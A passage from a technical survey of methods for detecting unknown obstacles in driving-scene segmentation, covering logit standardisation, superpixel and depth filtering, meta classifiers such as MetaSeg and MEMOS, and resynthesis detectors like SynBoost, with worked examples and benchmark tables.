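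For a known object in the wrong place, better uncertainty estimates are no remedy, because the network has no reason to be uncertain. Mu and colleagues give the example of a traffic cone, which is harmless at the roadside and dangerous in the driving lane. A network with a class for cones should label both correctly and with equal confidence. (The 19 Cityscapes classes don't include cones, so for a network trained on them a cone is an unknown object as well. A child or a bicycle is a cleaner example.)

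The simplest remedy is to use the label map and treat anything in the car's path that isn't labeled *road* as an obstacle. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan defines its task similarly. The rule also flags every car ahead, which is useful for braking but not for finding anomalies, and it misses any object that the network labels *road*. Distinguishing a car in its lane from a cone in the same place requires knowledge of where things belong, so Mu and colleagues trained their detector on images with familiar objects moved onto the road.

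## Adding information from neighbouring pixels without training a detector

In the previous section's strip, the kerb and the crate had similar entropies but very different labels and surroundings. Several fixed rules use such differences. They need no example anomalies and leave the original network's predictions unchanged. The simplest takes only a few lines of code.

### Standardising the largest logit

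Jung and colleagues designed Standardized Max Logits because the usual range of the maximum logit differs between predicted classes. The network first runs over the training images once. For each class c, the method collects the maximum logits of all pixels labelled c and records their mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c. In a new image, a pixel with maximum logit L and predicted class c has the standardised value

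S = (L − μ_c) / σ_c,

and its anomaly score is −S.

Suppose the maximum logit has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 3 for road, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 for train. An unknown object that the network labels *road* has a maximum logit of 14, and a real train has one of 9. The train looks more anomalous on the raw values because its logit is lower. After standardising, the object is 2 standard deviations below the road mean and the train is 0.25 below the train mean, so a threshold between them flags only the object.

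The next two steps use neighbouring pixels. *Border suppression* deals with false alarms at places like the kerb. It marks every pixel within eight pixels of a change of label, then replaces the marked scores with averages of nearby unmarked ones, working inwards over four rounds. *Smoothing* deals with isolated specks. It replaces each score with a weighted average over a 7 × 7 grid of points six pixels apart, which spans 37 pixels.

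Jung and colleagues measured the effect of each step on the 100 public Lost and Found images in Fishyscapes.

| Score | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Standardised by class | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| With border suppression | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| With border suppression and smoothing | 36.6% | 14.5% |

Standardising accounts for nearly all of the drop in FPR95, and the two neighbour steps, border suppression and smoothing, account for about half of the gain in average precision. Without standardising first, these two steps made the maximum logit perform slightly worse, probably because averaging across a border then mixes values on different scales. The full method took 75 milliseconds per image, compared with 60.5 for the network alone.

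The full method also reduced segmentation accuracy much less than the plain maximum logit did. At a threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous pixels, false alarms cut the network's mean IoU on Cityscapes from 80.3% to 26.2% with the maximum logit, but only to 68.7% with the full method.

Smoothing and border suppression can both erase real objects. Jung and colleagues warn that smoothing might remove obstacles as small as the specks. Border suppression could erase an object if the network gives it a patchwork of labels. Every pixel of the crate in the strip touches a pixel with a different label, so the whole crate counts as border and could get the road's score.

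A more serious weakness is that the class constants come from one camera and one set of streets. In their paper on residual pattern learning, Liu and colleagues tested the method on the 30 validation images of the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, which come from elsewhere. AUPRC was 18.6%, and FPR95 was 91.3%, close to what guessing would give. *SupLID* (Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) reports an AUPRC of 39.7% and an FPR95 of 4.5% for the plain maximum logit with the same kind of network. If ordinary road in the new images has a maximum logit of 14 instead of 20, it gets the same anomaly score as the unknown object in the example above.

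On Lost and Found, recorded with the same setup as Cityscapes, standardising still raised this kind of network's AUPRC from 14.9% to 22.7%. The constants depend only on predicted labels, so an easy remedy to try is recomputing them on unlabelled footage from the new camera.

### Scoring groups of similar pixels

A smoothing grid has the same shape everywhere, so it mixes an object's scores with those of the road around it. SupLID instead divides the image into *superpixels*, small patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, whose edges tend to follow the edges of objects. A two-megapixel image has roughly 10,000 patches of about 200 pixels each. It then assigns each patch the average energy score of its pixels.

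This step alone raised average AUPRC across five test sets only slightly, from 31.4% to 33.9%. Almost all of the gain came from Fishyscapes Static, which was made by pasting objects into scenes, perhaps leaving edges that are easy to follow.

SupLID gains more from a second factor, which compares each patch's features with those of patches from the training images. It uses *local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data has around a point. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows in proportion to rᵈ. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

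LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k)].

Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a value of about 1.4. Three neighbours at distances 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 7.1, because nearly all the neighbours appear within a small increase in radius. Points outside the normal data tend to have high values.

For each class, SupLID keeps the 400 training patches with the lowest LID as references. It then multiplies each reference's features by that reference's LID. This is meant to reverse the usual pattern, so that familiar patches have a higher LID, measured against the references, than unfamiliar ones. The final score is the patch's average confidence multiplied by this LID, and a low score signals an anomaly.

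The argument for rescaling the references is informal, but the results support it. Used alone as the score, LID had an average AUPRC of 15.2% without the rescaling and 37.5% with it. The complete method reached 45.4%. When Udayangani and colleagues replaced LID with the plain average distance to the nearest references, the figure was 39.7%, so much of the improvement comes simply from comparing features with the training data.

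On the hidden test images of the obstacle track, SupLID raised AUPRC from 24.8% to 59.8%. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, AUPRC rose from 16.1% to 24.9%, but FPR95 also rose, from 41.8% to 50.1%. The method ranked some obstacles higher there while making the hardest ones more difficult to detect.

Groups can also be whole objects. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) uses SAM 3, a general-purpose segmentation model that outlines whatever a user points at or names. It prompts SAM 3 with a regular grid of points and averages the anomaly scores within each outlined region. It then prompts SAM 3 by name for road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives all those pixels the lowest score in the image.

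These steps can follow any detector. For PixOOD, an existing detector, averaging raised average precision on Lost and Found from 40.6% to 66.5%, but also raised FPR95 from 8.9% to 13.0%, since a few noisy pixels can raise the score of a whole familiar region. Removing the known background improved the two figures to 73.1% and 5.2%. But with the team's own detector, removing the background raised FPR95 from 6.7% to 11.0%. SAM 3 may sometimes include an obstacle in its outline of the road, which would give the obstacle the lowest score. The full method is also hard to use in a car because it takes 7.7 seconds per image, three quarters of which is spent running SAM 3.

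### Comparing narrow and wide views

An object in the road may look like a car judged by its surroundings but like something else up close. MOoSe, Galesso and colleagues' multi-head method, compares such views within a single network. It uses the *spatial pyramid* found in many segmentation networks, where several filters process the same features in parallel. In the common DeepLabV3 design, one filter covers a single position and three others cover 3 × 3 grids with spacings of 12, 24 and 36 positions, so the widest grid spans 73 positions. The network normally combines the filters' results before assigning a label.

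MOoSe adds a small head to each filter and trains only these heads to label pixels, using the ordinary training images. No head is trained to detect anomalies. The anomaly score is the entropy of the average of five predictions, four from the new heads and one from the original network. If three predictions assign all probability to *car* and two to *wall*, each has zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of 0.67. The maximum of the averaged logits also works as a score.

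The team replaced people, vehicles, poles and signs with random noise to check whether the heads use context differently. Heads with wider spacing kept more of their accuracy on the hidden objects, which they could only have recognised from the surroundings.

On StreetHazards, MOoSe raised AUPRC for entropy from 11.9% to 15.4%, while an ensemble of five networks reached 13.4%. MOoSe took 121 milliseconds per image, compared with 113 for the original network and 583 for the ensemble. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the ensemble, because each member trained on only 67% of the data, which made ensembles worse in earlier work.

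Differences in context explain only part of the improvement. In a test on real street photographs, the extra heads raised AUPRC by 2.9 points with mixed spacings and by 1.5 to 2.0 points when all filters had the same spacing. Most of the gain may come from averaging several predictions.

The heads' predictions also differ for some familiar objects, including a street sign and, in the supplement, the rear of an unusual pickup truck. Galesso and colleagues consider false alarms on small objects an inherent weakness of the method.

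MOoSe and Standardized Max Logits each did better on a different benchmark. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, MOoSe reached an AUPRC of 13.6%, against 31.1% for Standardized Max Logits. On RoadAnomaly, MOoSe scored higher, with 43.6% against 25.8%. But the MOoSe network for that test was trained on BDD100K, a different driving dataset, and scored 37.9% using only the maximum logit, so the underlying network seems to have mattered more than the extra heads.

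### Filtering segments by size, position and depth

A threshold can also produce candidates, with filters then removing those that are unlikely to be obstacles. Varghese and colleagues do this with their detector, which flags low road confidence using SAM 2, the predecessor of SAM 3. They prompt SAM 2 with three points near the bottom of the image marked as road, two near the top marked as background, and a box around the lower 70% of the image. The filters could also be applied after a different detector.

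1. Widen the road area by 10 pixels to absorb thin strips along its edges, flag pixels with a score above 0.5 and join neighbouring flagged pixels into segments.
2. Delete segments of 500 pixels or more that touch the bottom of the image, which are usually the car's own hood.
3. Delete segments smaller than 200 pixels.
4. Delete segments that lie flat on the road.

The last step needs an estimate of depth. Depth Anything V2, a model that estimates depth from a single photograph, gives each pixel a relative value between 0 and 1, with higher values for closer surfaces. One reference value for the whole road wouldn't work, because the road stretches from the car into the distance. The method therefore compares each candidate with a ring of road around it. It expands the candidate by a fixed number of pixels, keeps only the road pixels and removes the candidate itself. The difference is

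Δ = |median depth inside the candidate − median depth in the ring|,

and the candidate stays only if Δ is at least 0.001.

Around a manhole cover, the closer road below and the more distant road above roughly balance out, so the two medians are almost equal. If they are 0.4052 and 0.4050, Δ is 0.0002 and the filter deletes the candidate. An upright box blocks the view of road farther away, so it appears closer than its ring. If the medians are 0.412 and 0.405, Δ is 0.007 and the filter keeps the box.

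Varghese and colleagues measured segment-level F1 on Lost and Found and on Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS), a set of 20 videos with 1,129 labelled frames.

| Filters applied so far | F1, SOS | F1, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| Widened road area | 2.9% | 48.9% |
| Hood filter | 2.9% | 49.1% |
| Minimum size | 23.0% | 48.9% |
| Depth check | 33.7% | 49.6% |

An F1 of 2.9% corresponds to about 66 errors (false alarms and misses) for every hit. The size filter reduces this to about 7, and the depth check to about 4. Most of the original false alarms on SOS were small fragments, so deleting the hood made no noticeable difference. On Lost and Found, the filters had little effect.

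The pixel scores on SOS were already high before filtering, with an AUPRC of 93.3%, because tiny fragments contain too few pixels to affect them much.

The filters don't help with anomalies off the road, so the method's AUPRC on RoadAnomaly21 was only 14.6%, about what guessing would give. Varghese and colleagues also acknowledge that the depth check is unsuited to flat debris and spills, which they consider less dangerous than upright obstacles.

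### Limits of fixed rules

An average of pixel scores can't exceed the highest of them, and a filter can only delete candidates. If the network labels a dog *road* and all the dog's pixels score like ordinary road, neither method will find the dog. SupLID and MOoSe use other information from inside the network, which might still reveal it. But SupLID multiplies that information by the network's confidence, and Udayangani and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its performance.

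The shape of the road can reveal some objects that a network confidently mislabels. In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger (2026) use Mask2Former, a network that predicts whole regions instead of classifying pixels one by one. They fill in the outline of its road region and treat any gaps as candidate anomalies, however confident the network is about them. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 known classes. Gaps that match none of them well are classed as anomalies.

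On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, this raised average precision to 67.4%, from 17.2% for the method that Yan and Elger built on. It reached 75.0% when CLIP could also choose descriptions such as "something unusual in a driving scene". On the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly images, however, AUPRC fell from 94.1% to 92.8%. The rule would also miss the dog labelled *road*, because the dog leaves no gap.

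The rules also depend on constants that may not suit another camera or network. Yan and Elger find the road by taking region number 20 from Mask2Former's list of outputs, and another trained copy may use a different number. Varghese and colleagues place points in the image on the assumption that the camera faces forward, and a nearby obstacle can cover one of the points meant to mark road.

A minimum region size also limits how far away an object can be detected. An object that covers 800 pixels at 25 metres covers about 200 at 50 metres, and beyond that a 200-pixel filter deletes it. Halving the image's width and height in pixels reduces this limit to 25 metres. In the default procedure for SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues use minimum sizes of 500 pixels for the anomaly track and 50 for the obstacle track. They based these on the smallest real objects in each set, but nobody knows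 in advance how small the objects on a new road will be.

Varghese and colleagues used the same size limits on five datasets without tuning them, but their filters added 31 points of F1 on SOS and less than one on Lost and Found. With labelled examples of correct and false alarms, a small classifier could learn to weigh size, position and uncertainty instead of applying a separate cutoff to each.

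## Training a detector on the network's own predictions

A *meta classifier* is a small classifier that separates another network's correct predictions from its wrong ones. Researchers call it "meta" because its input is the other network's output. Training one requires annotated images on which the segmentation network has made mistakes. The images don't have to contain unknown objects, because networks also mislabel many familiar things, and comparing the label map with the annotation shows where. It is less certain that a classifier trained on ordinary mistakes will also detect unknown objects.

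There are two main designs. MetaSeg gives each segment a single score, while MEMOS gives every pixel its own.

### Scoring whole segments

*Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Colling and colleagues, 2018) introduced MetaSeg, which estimates how good a predicted segment is when no annotation is available. It works in four steps.

1. Cut the label map into segments, each a connected group of pixels with the same label.
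2. Divide each segment into interior and border. A pixel is in the interior if all eight of its neighbours belong to the same segment.
3. Compute features for the segment: its average uncertainty (overall, in the interior and on the border), its size, the ratio of its size to its border, and the average softmax value of each class.
4. Fit a small model that predicts from these features whether the segment overlaps a real object of its class at all (*meta classification*), or how large the IoU is (*meta regression*).

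The second step is needed because uncertainty is usually high along borders. A small segment is mostly border, so a single average would make it look suspicious even if its interior had low uncertainty. The ratio in the third step reflects the segment's shape. A block of 60 by 50 pixels has 3,000 pixels, 216 of them on the border, so its ratio is 13.9, while a line of 3,000 pixels, one pixel wide, is all border and has a ratio of 1.

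MetaSeg measures each pixel's uncertainty in two ways. One is normalised entropy, and the other is the *probability margin*,

M = 1 − p₁ + p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest softmax values. A kerb pixel split evenly between road and sidewalk has a margin of 1, the maximum, but an entropy of only 0.24. The margin is therefore already at its highest when two classes tie, whereas entropy keeps rising as the probability spreads over more classes.

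For meta classification, Rottmann and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up the features x₁ to xₙ with learned weights and turns the sum into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))).

They used the 500 Cityscapes validation images, half to fit the model and half to test it. The stronger of their two segmentation networks produced 45,194 segments with an interior, and 11,331 of these overlapped no real object of the predicted class. The model separated these wrong segments from the rest with an AUROC of 87.7%, compared with 77.9% for average entropy alone. In meta regression, the features explained 75% of the variation in IoU, compared with 49% for entropy alone. An automatic selection procedure picked the average margin in the interior as the first feature.

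At its default cutoff, the classifier caught 60% of the stronger network's wrong segments and 85% of the weaker network's, even though it separated right from wrong segments slightly less well for the weaker network (AUROC 86.8%). The weaker network got 42% of its segments wrong, compared with 25% for the stronger one, and a logistic regression fitted to more wrong examples predicts "wrong" more readily. As segmentation networks improve, the cutoff may need adjusting to catch the same share of their mistakes.

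A later version adds information about neighbouring segments, since a segment labelled *person* is more suspicious if it is surrounded by sky. Heinert, Tilgner and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty and Prediction Quality Estimation for Semantic Segmentation via Graph Neural Networks*, used a graph neural network to combine each segment's features with those of the segments it touches. This raised AUROC by up to 1.78 percentage points over models without neighbour information. With a strong segmentation network, there was little left to gain, because logistic regression already reached 95.1% and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, reached 96.0%. All these tests used familiar data, in which a person in the sky must be very rare. Neighbours might help more with unknown objects, but the experiments didn't test that.

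### Tractors and highway fences

Oberdiek and colleagues tested whether a MetaSeg model trained only on familiar data could find unknown objects, assuming that such objects mostly cause suspicious predictions. Their version computes 75 features per segment, including variances as well as averages, and a small neural network uses them to predict the segment's IoU. The method flags segments with a low predicted IoU.

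They ran it on about 2,100 images from A2D2, which includes highways and countryside. These included every image with a tractor, an unknown class. The detector flagged segments with a predicted IoU below 0.5 that were at least 128 pixels high and wide. It found 77.3% of the tractors. Most it missed were largely hidden by other vehicles or standing in a field instead of on the road. On average it flagged 0.82 segments per image, compared with 0.06 on Cityscapes test images.

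The 77.3% probably rests on few examples. Tractors made up 1.3% of the flagged segments, or about 22 of roughly 1,700.

Most of the flagged segments were highway fences, trees and grassland, buildings (largely tunnels and bridges), and trucks. Trucks are a familiar class, but large ones are rare in city streets. The rise from 0.06 to 0.82 segments per image is therefore mainly due to new surroundings and poor segmentation, and only slightly to unknown classes. That suits the team's purpose of finding images worth annotating for the next version of the network. It is a drawback if an alarm is supposed to mean "unknown object", although the detector flagged almost no pedestrians or poles, which are common in Cityscapes.

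The test also provides little evidence about small obstacles. The average object in Lost and Found covers about as many pixels as a 41 × 41 square, far below the test's minimum object size.

Cutting up the label map also has a limitation, because a mislabeled object may not get its own segment. If the network labels a dog *road*, the dog's pixels become part of the large road segment, which gets a good score because almost all of it really is road.

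### Deleting false alarms from an entropy threshold

A meta classifier can also remove false detections made by a deliberately oversensitive detector. *MetaFusion* (2019) applies this idea to rare known classes, such as people. It divides each class's softmax value by that class's share of the training pixels, so that more pixels are labeled as rare classes. Suppose a pixel has a softmax value of 0.70 for road and 0.10 for person, and the two classes make up 35% and 1% of the training pixels. The adjusted values are 2 for road and 10 for person, so the label changes from *road* to *person*. The adjustment finds more people but also creates false detections, which the meta classifier is meant to remove.

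Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk do the same with unknown objects, using a low entropy threshold to produce the candidates. Here, a segment is a connected group of pixels above the threshold, whatever their labels. Each segment has 83 features, including those in MetaSeg, variances, the position of the segment's centre in the image and the share of surrounding pixels with each label.

In the earlier example strip, a threshold of 0.1 produced two candidates, the kerb and the crate. Three features are enough to show how they differ.

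| Feature | Kerb (pixels 3–4) | Crate (pixels 6–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Size in pixels | 2 | 4 |
| Share of neighbouring pixels labelled *road* | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the fitted sum is 6 × (road share) + 0.5 × (size) − 6. It is −2 for the kerb and 2 for the crate, and the logistic formula converts these to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88 that the candidate is a real object. The classifier deletes the kerb and keeps the crate, although the kerb has the higher entropy.

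Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk applied the meta classifier to the candidates from their threshold sweep with the unmodified network. At a threshold of 0.3, it cut false alarms from 7,349 to 412, while missed objects rose from 218 to 302. The classifier can only delete candidates, so it can't reduce the number of missed objects. The total was 714 errors, compared with 1,242 at the best threshold without the classifier, 0.6.

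| Entropy threshold | Share of false alarms deleted | False alarms left | Found objects lost again | Missed objects in all | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 386 | 237 | 314 | 700 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 454 | 171 | 307 | 761 |
| 0.3 | 94% | 412 | 84 | 302 | 714 |
| 0.4 | 91% | 280 | 58 | 435 | 715 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 94 | 24 | 686 | 780 |
| 0.6 | 84% | 26 | 9 | 1,093 | 1,119 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 3 | 1 | 1,512 | 1,515 |

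A much lower starting threshold works better with the meta classifier. Going below 0.3 has little benefit, though, because the classifier then deletes nearly all the extra objects detected at the lower threshold. The total is slightly smaller at 0.1, but 3.2% of the road's pixels remain flagged, compared with 0.09% at 0.3.

The meta classifier uses information beyond the network's confidence. Among the candidates at 0.3, it separated real objects from false alarms with an AUROC of 0.97, while the maximum softmax probability reached 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

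Even so, 412 false alarms in 1,203 images would be more than three per second at ten images per second, and the system would still miss 18% of the objects.

The paper's main claim is a 52% reduction in errors from combining the meta classifier with a network retrained to give high entropy on example anomalies. That combination made 598 errors. The meta classifier alone reduces errors by 43%, so it contributes most of the improvement.

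### What the cross-validation leaves open

These results come from *leave-one-out cross-validation* on the Lost and Found test set. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk fitted the model to all the candidate segments except one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for every segment. Each fit therefore used thousands of other labelled segments from the same camera and streets. Lost and Found also contains several images of the same scenes, so when the held-out segment was a crate, the training examples may have included the same crate photographed from a little farther away.

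The result is good evidence that the softmax output contains enough information to tell most real objects from false alarms, but it doesn't show that a classifier fitted on one set of roads and objects would remove 94% of the false alarms on another. The comparison with the plain threshold is also uneven, because both methods were tuned on the test annotations, but the threshold had only one number to set (0.6), while the logistic regression had a weight for each of its 83 features. Leaving out a whole scene or type of object at a time would be a fairer test.

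In *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution Objects*, Maag, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested meta classifiers in a setting closer to real use. They fitted the classifiers on labelled videos of obstacles and applied them to other videos, recorded from a moving car, in which dogs, balls and bags cross the street. The system found such objects, but many false alarms remained, including people's legs, parts of the sidewalk and shadows. The street videos have no annotations, so there are no error rates to compare with the 412 and 302. The segmentation network had also been retrained for high entropy, which should have made the task easier.

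A more flexible classifier improves the scores but doesn't settle this question. Runtas and Petković (2024), in *Neural Network Meta Classifier*, replaced their 76-parameter version of the logistic regression with a small neural network that has 17,176 parameters. AUROC rose from 0.934 to 0.968 and AUPRC from 0.68 to 0.84, and the gain was most noticeable for very small segments. But they used the same leave-one-out procedure on the same images, and a model with more parameters has more capacity to memorise recurring scenes.

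The practical gain at their settings is also small. They used a retrained network with an entropy threshold of 0.7, which in the original experiment gave 135 false alarms and 879 missed objects before any deletion. Logistic regression reduced the false alarms to 21 but discarded two correct detections. Even a perfect classifier could correct only 23 more errors, and the 879 objects would still be missed. A better classifier would be more useful at a threshold of 0.3, where there are more false alarms to delete.

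Logistic regression is also easier to inspect, because each feature has a single weight. Runtas and Petković argue that using the other model loses little interpretability. They ranked the features by their importance to the logistic regression and added them one at a time. Both models improved similarly, and the logistic regression gained almost nothing after the first 21 features.

Meta classifiers are difficult to compare with other detectors. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* that deleting segments produces a cleaned-up mask instead of a score for every pixel. The usual metrics, AUPRC and FPR95, can't be calculated without those scores.

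### A second network that reads the two maps

MEMOS, from Gummadi and colleagues, produces a score for every pixel. It stacks the label map and the entropy map like the colour channels of an image and feeds them to a U-Net. A U-Net shrinks its input in stages, so that each value summarises a wider area, then enlarges it again, adding back fine detail from the earlier stages. The score for each pixel can therefore depend on the labels and entropy of a large area around it.

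The training target is a mask with y = 1 where the segmentation network's label is wrong and y = 0 where it is right. The U-Net outputs a score s between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy,

−[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)].

A mislabelled pixel with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. After training, the score serves directly as the anomaly score, with high values indicating an anomaly.

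An earlier paper, *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality* (2018), also gave a second network the predicted mask and an uncertainty map, but it included the photograph too and had the network predict the quality of the whole segmentation. Gummadi and colleagues left out the photograph to prevent overfitting and save computation.

Unlike a deleting classifier, MEMOS scores every pixel, so it can flag regions where entropy is low, such as a shoebox-sized object confidently labelled *car*.

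The choice of training images may limit the detector's performance. Gummadi and colleagues trained it on 500 images from the Cityscapes training set, which the segmentation network had already learned from. A network makes fewer mistakes on such images than on new ones, and the remaining mistakes may be of a different kind. Heinert and colleagues say that meta models need a small held-out dataset for training, and the extra annotation seems worth the effort.

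### How much the added network contributes

The complete MEMOS system also retrains the segmentation network to give high entropy on blurred objects. Gummadi and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together. As a control, they built a segmentation network with extra layers and as many parameters as the original network and the U-Net combined.

| Detector | Lost and Found: AUPRC | FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found: AUPRC | FPR95 | Fishyscapes Static: AUPRC | FPR95 |
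|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, original network | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Control with extra layers | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| U-Net added, no retraining | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Entropy, retrained network | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| U-Net and retraining (MEMOS) | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

On its own, the U-Net raised AUPRC from 0.44 to 0.48 on Lost and Found and from 0.35 to 0.39 on Fishyscapes Static, but AUPRC stayed at 0.13 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. These figures are averages over three random seeds, and the gain on Static is no larger than the variation between seeds. The U-Net lowered FPR95 on Lost and Found but raised it on both Fishyscapes sets.

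Most of the improvement in AUPRC came from retraining. Retraining alone provided 0.20 of the full system's 0.26 gain on Lost and Found, and 0.09 of 0.10 and 0.26 of 0.30 on the two Fishyscapes sets. Adding the U-Net to the retrained network again improved FPR95 on Lost and Found but made it much worse on the Fishyscapes sets, where it rose from 0.24 to 0.46 and from 0.15 to 0.35.

Gummadi and colleagues also added their U-Net to the network that Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk retrained. This raised AUPRC by 0.02 to 0.03 on each test set, but FPR95 also rose slightly on both Fishyscapes sets. The pattern has appeared with three versions of the segmentation network, so it is unlikely to come from a single training run.

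A plausible explanation is that the U-Net improves the ranking of most unknown objects but makes the hardest ones harder to detect. If an object has low entropy and a label that fits its surroundings, the U-Net will score it as a correct prediction. FPR95 is especially sensitive to such objects.

The U-Net beat the control in AUPRC on all three sets, and Gummadi and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a separate module doesn't come only from its added parameters. But the extra layers had made the control worse at its main task, with a mean IoU on Cityscapes of 0.80, compared with 0.89 for the original network. Poor training could therefore explain its poor detection, which makes the comparison weaker evidence than it appears.

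Context can cause false alarms as well as prevent them. Gummadi and colleagues say the U-Net detected the dog and wrongly flagged the bus mirror, both described earlier, because it uses neighbouring pixels and so favours connected regions. A plain threshold might have flagged only scattered pixels of the mirror, which a size filter could remove, but a connected region would be more likely to survive the filter.

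The clearest advantage of MEMOS is its speed. Gummadi and colleagues timed the detectors on two-megapixel images.

| Detector | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|
| Segmentation network with softmax or entropy score | 24.5 |
| MEMOS | 30.9 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 73.5 |
| ODIN | 620.2 |
| Control with extra layers | 816.9 |
| SynBoost | 1,055.5 |

The U-Net adds 6.4 milliseconds, which still allows about 32 images per second. SynBoost, a detector that compares the photograph with a version regenerated from the label map, takes more than a second. The control ran on a different graphics card because it was too demanding for the card used in the other tests. Its slowness shows that parameter count is a poor guide to running time, because a filter applied to a full two-megapixel map needs 256 times as many operations as the same filter applied after the map's height and width have been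 halved four times.

### Whether ordinary mistakes are the right training examples

Every label the network can give to an unknown object is wrong, so a perfect detector of wrong labels would flag all unknown objects, even if it had never been trained on any.

A detector trained with cross-entropy learns to estimate the share of training segments with the same features that were wrong, because that score minimizes the loss. If 99% of the training segments with a neat outline, a plausible size and low entropy were correct, a well-fitted detector gives the next such segment a 1% probability of being wrong. It gives the same 1% to a sofa that the network has labelled *car*, if that segment has the same features. The training data contained no sofas, so the score can't reflect how often such segments turn out to be sofas.

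Some unknown objects appear in the Cityscapes images, but they provide no examples either. Their pixels are often void, and Rottmann and colleagues exclude unannotated areas from their analysis.

The detector should therefore transfer to unknown objects that produce the same symptoms as ordinary mistakes, such as patches of several classes or an uncertain interior. The badly segmented tractor mentioned earlier is an example. The higher FPR95 of MEMOS on the Fishyscapes sets is consistent with some objects there lacking these symptoms.

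Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) compare the two tasks more directly in *Better than Average*. They reduced each image's uncertainty map to a single score and tested how well various types of score identified poor segmentations and unfamiliar images. The test sets included street scenes, medical scans and microscope images. The average of all values above a fixed threshold was the worst type of score for finding unfamiliar images but did well at finding poor segmentations.

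One of their methods needs no examples of mistakes. It describes each map with several numbers for how high the uncertainty is and how it is arranged in the image, then fits a probability distribution to the maps of familiar images. It flags an image whose map is improbable under this distribution. Overall, it was among the best methods for finding unfamiliar images. On three test sets, though, its ranking on the two tasks was reversed, and the most improbable maps belonged to badly segmented images that weren't the unfamiliar ones. Success at finding mistakes therefore doesn't guarantee success at finding unfamiliar inputs, at least when the detector gives one result per image.

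Training a detector on examples of unfamiliar objects seems to help more than training it on additional errors. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports tests of ObsNet, a separate network trained to detect a segmentation network's errors. On the simulated street scenes of StreetHazards, ObsNet's AUPRC for unknown objects was 10.6%. Provoking additional errors during training raised this to 10.9%, while training on images with artificially generated outliers raised it to 15.6%. On a set of real street photographs, the corresponding figures were 1.0%, 1.7% and 5.5%.

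## Training a detector that also sees the image or internal features

Detectors that use only a segmentation network's output miss unfamiliar objects when that output looks normal, as when the network confidently labels a dog *road*. The dog is still visible in the photograph, and the network's intermediate features may also differ where the dog is, so several detectors use the photograph, the features or both. Nearly all of them keep the segmentation network *frozen*, meaning that training the detector doesn't change the network's weights or the labels it predicts.

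### Redrawing the photograph from its labels

In a method called resynthesis, Lis and colleagues generate a new street image from the predicted labels and look for places where it differs from the photograph.

1. The segmentation network produces a label map.
2. A generator, trained to turn Cityscapes label maps into realistic images, draws a scene from that map alone.
3. A *discrepancy network* compares the drawn scene with the photograph and gives every pixel an anomaly score.

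For the dog labelled *road*, the generator draws plain asphalt, which looks nothing like the photograph.

The discrepancy network has to learn which differences between the two images matter, so it compares their features at several scales and also receives the label map. Subtracting one image from the other wouldn't work, because a label map contains no colours or textures, so the generator may draw a grey car where the photograph shows a red one.

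Training the discrepancy network requires no unknown objects. Lis and colleagues take a correct label map, change the labels of some randomly chosen objects, for example from *car* to *person*, and generate an image from the changed map. The network learns to mark the objects whose labels were changed.

On Lost and Found and RoadAnomaly, the method had a higher AUROC than dropout variance when both used one segmentation network, and it also beat the variance of a four-network ensemble when both used another. A variant that skipped the drawn image and compared the photograph directly with the label map was less accurate but still competitive, so the computationally demanding drawing step may account for only part of the benefit.

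### Combining resynthesis with uncertainty

When the network breaks an unknown object into patches of several classes, the generator can't draw anything sensible from them, so the resynthesis comparison is unreliable. But entropy is often high there. Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021) combine the two signals in a detector called SynBoost, described in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*.

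SynBoost gives its comparison network three extra maps: softmax entropy, the probability margin used in MetaSeg, and a *perceptual difference* between the photograph x and the drawn image r,

V = Σᵢ (1/Mᵢ) ‖Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(r)‖₁.

Here Fᵢ is the features in layer i of a pretrained image classifier, and Mᵢ is the number of features in that layer. The formula averages the absolute differences within each layer and adds up the averages. Features depend less on exact colour than pixels do, so a car of the wrong colour should matter less than a missing dog. Finally, SynBoost takes a weighted average of the comparison network's output and the three maps.

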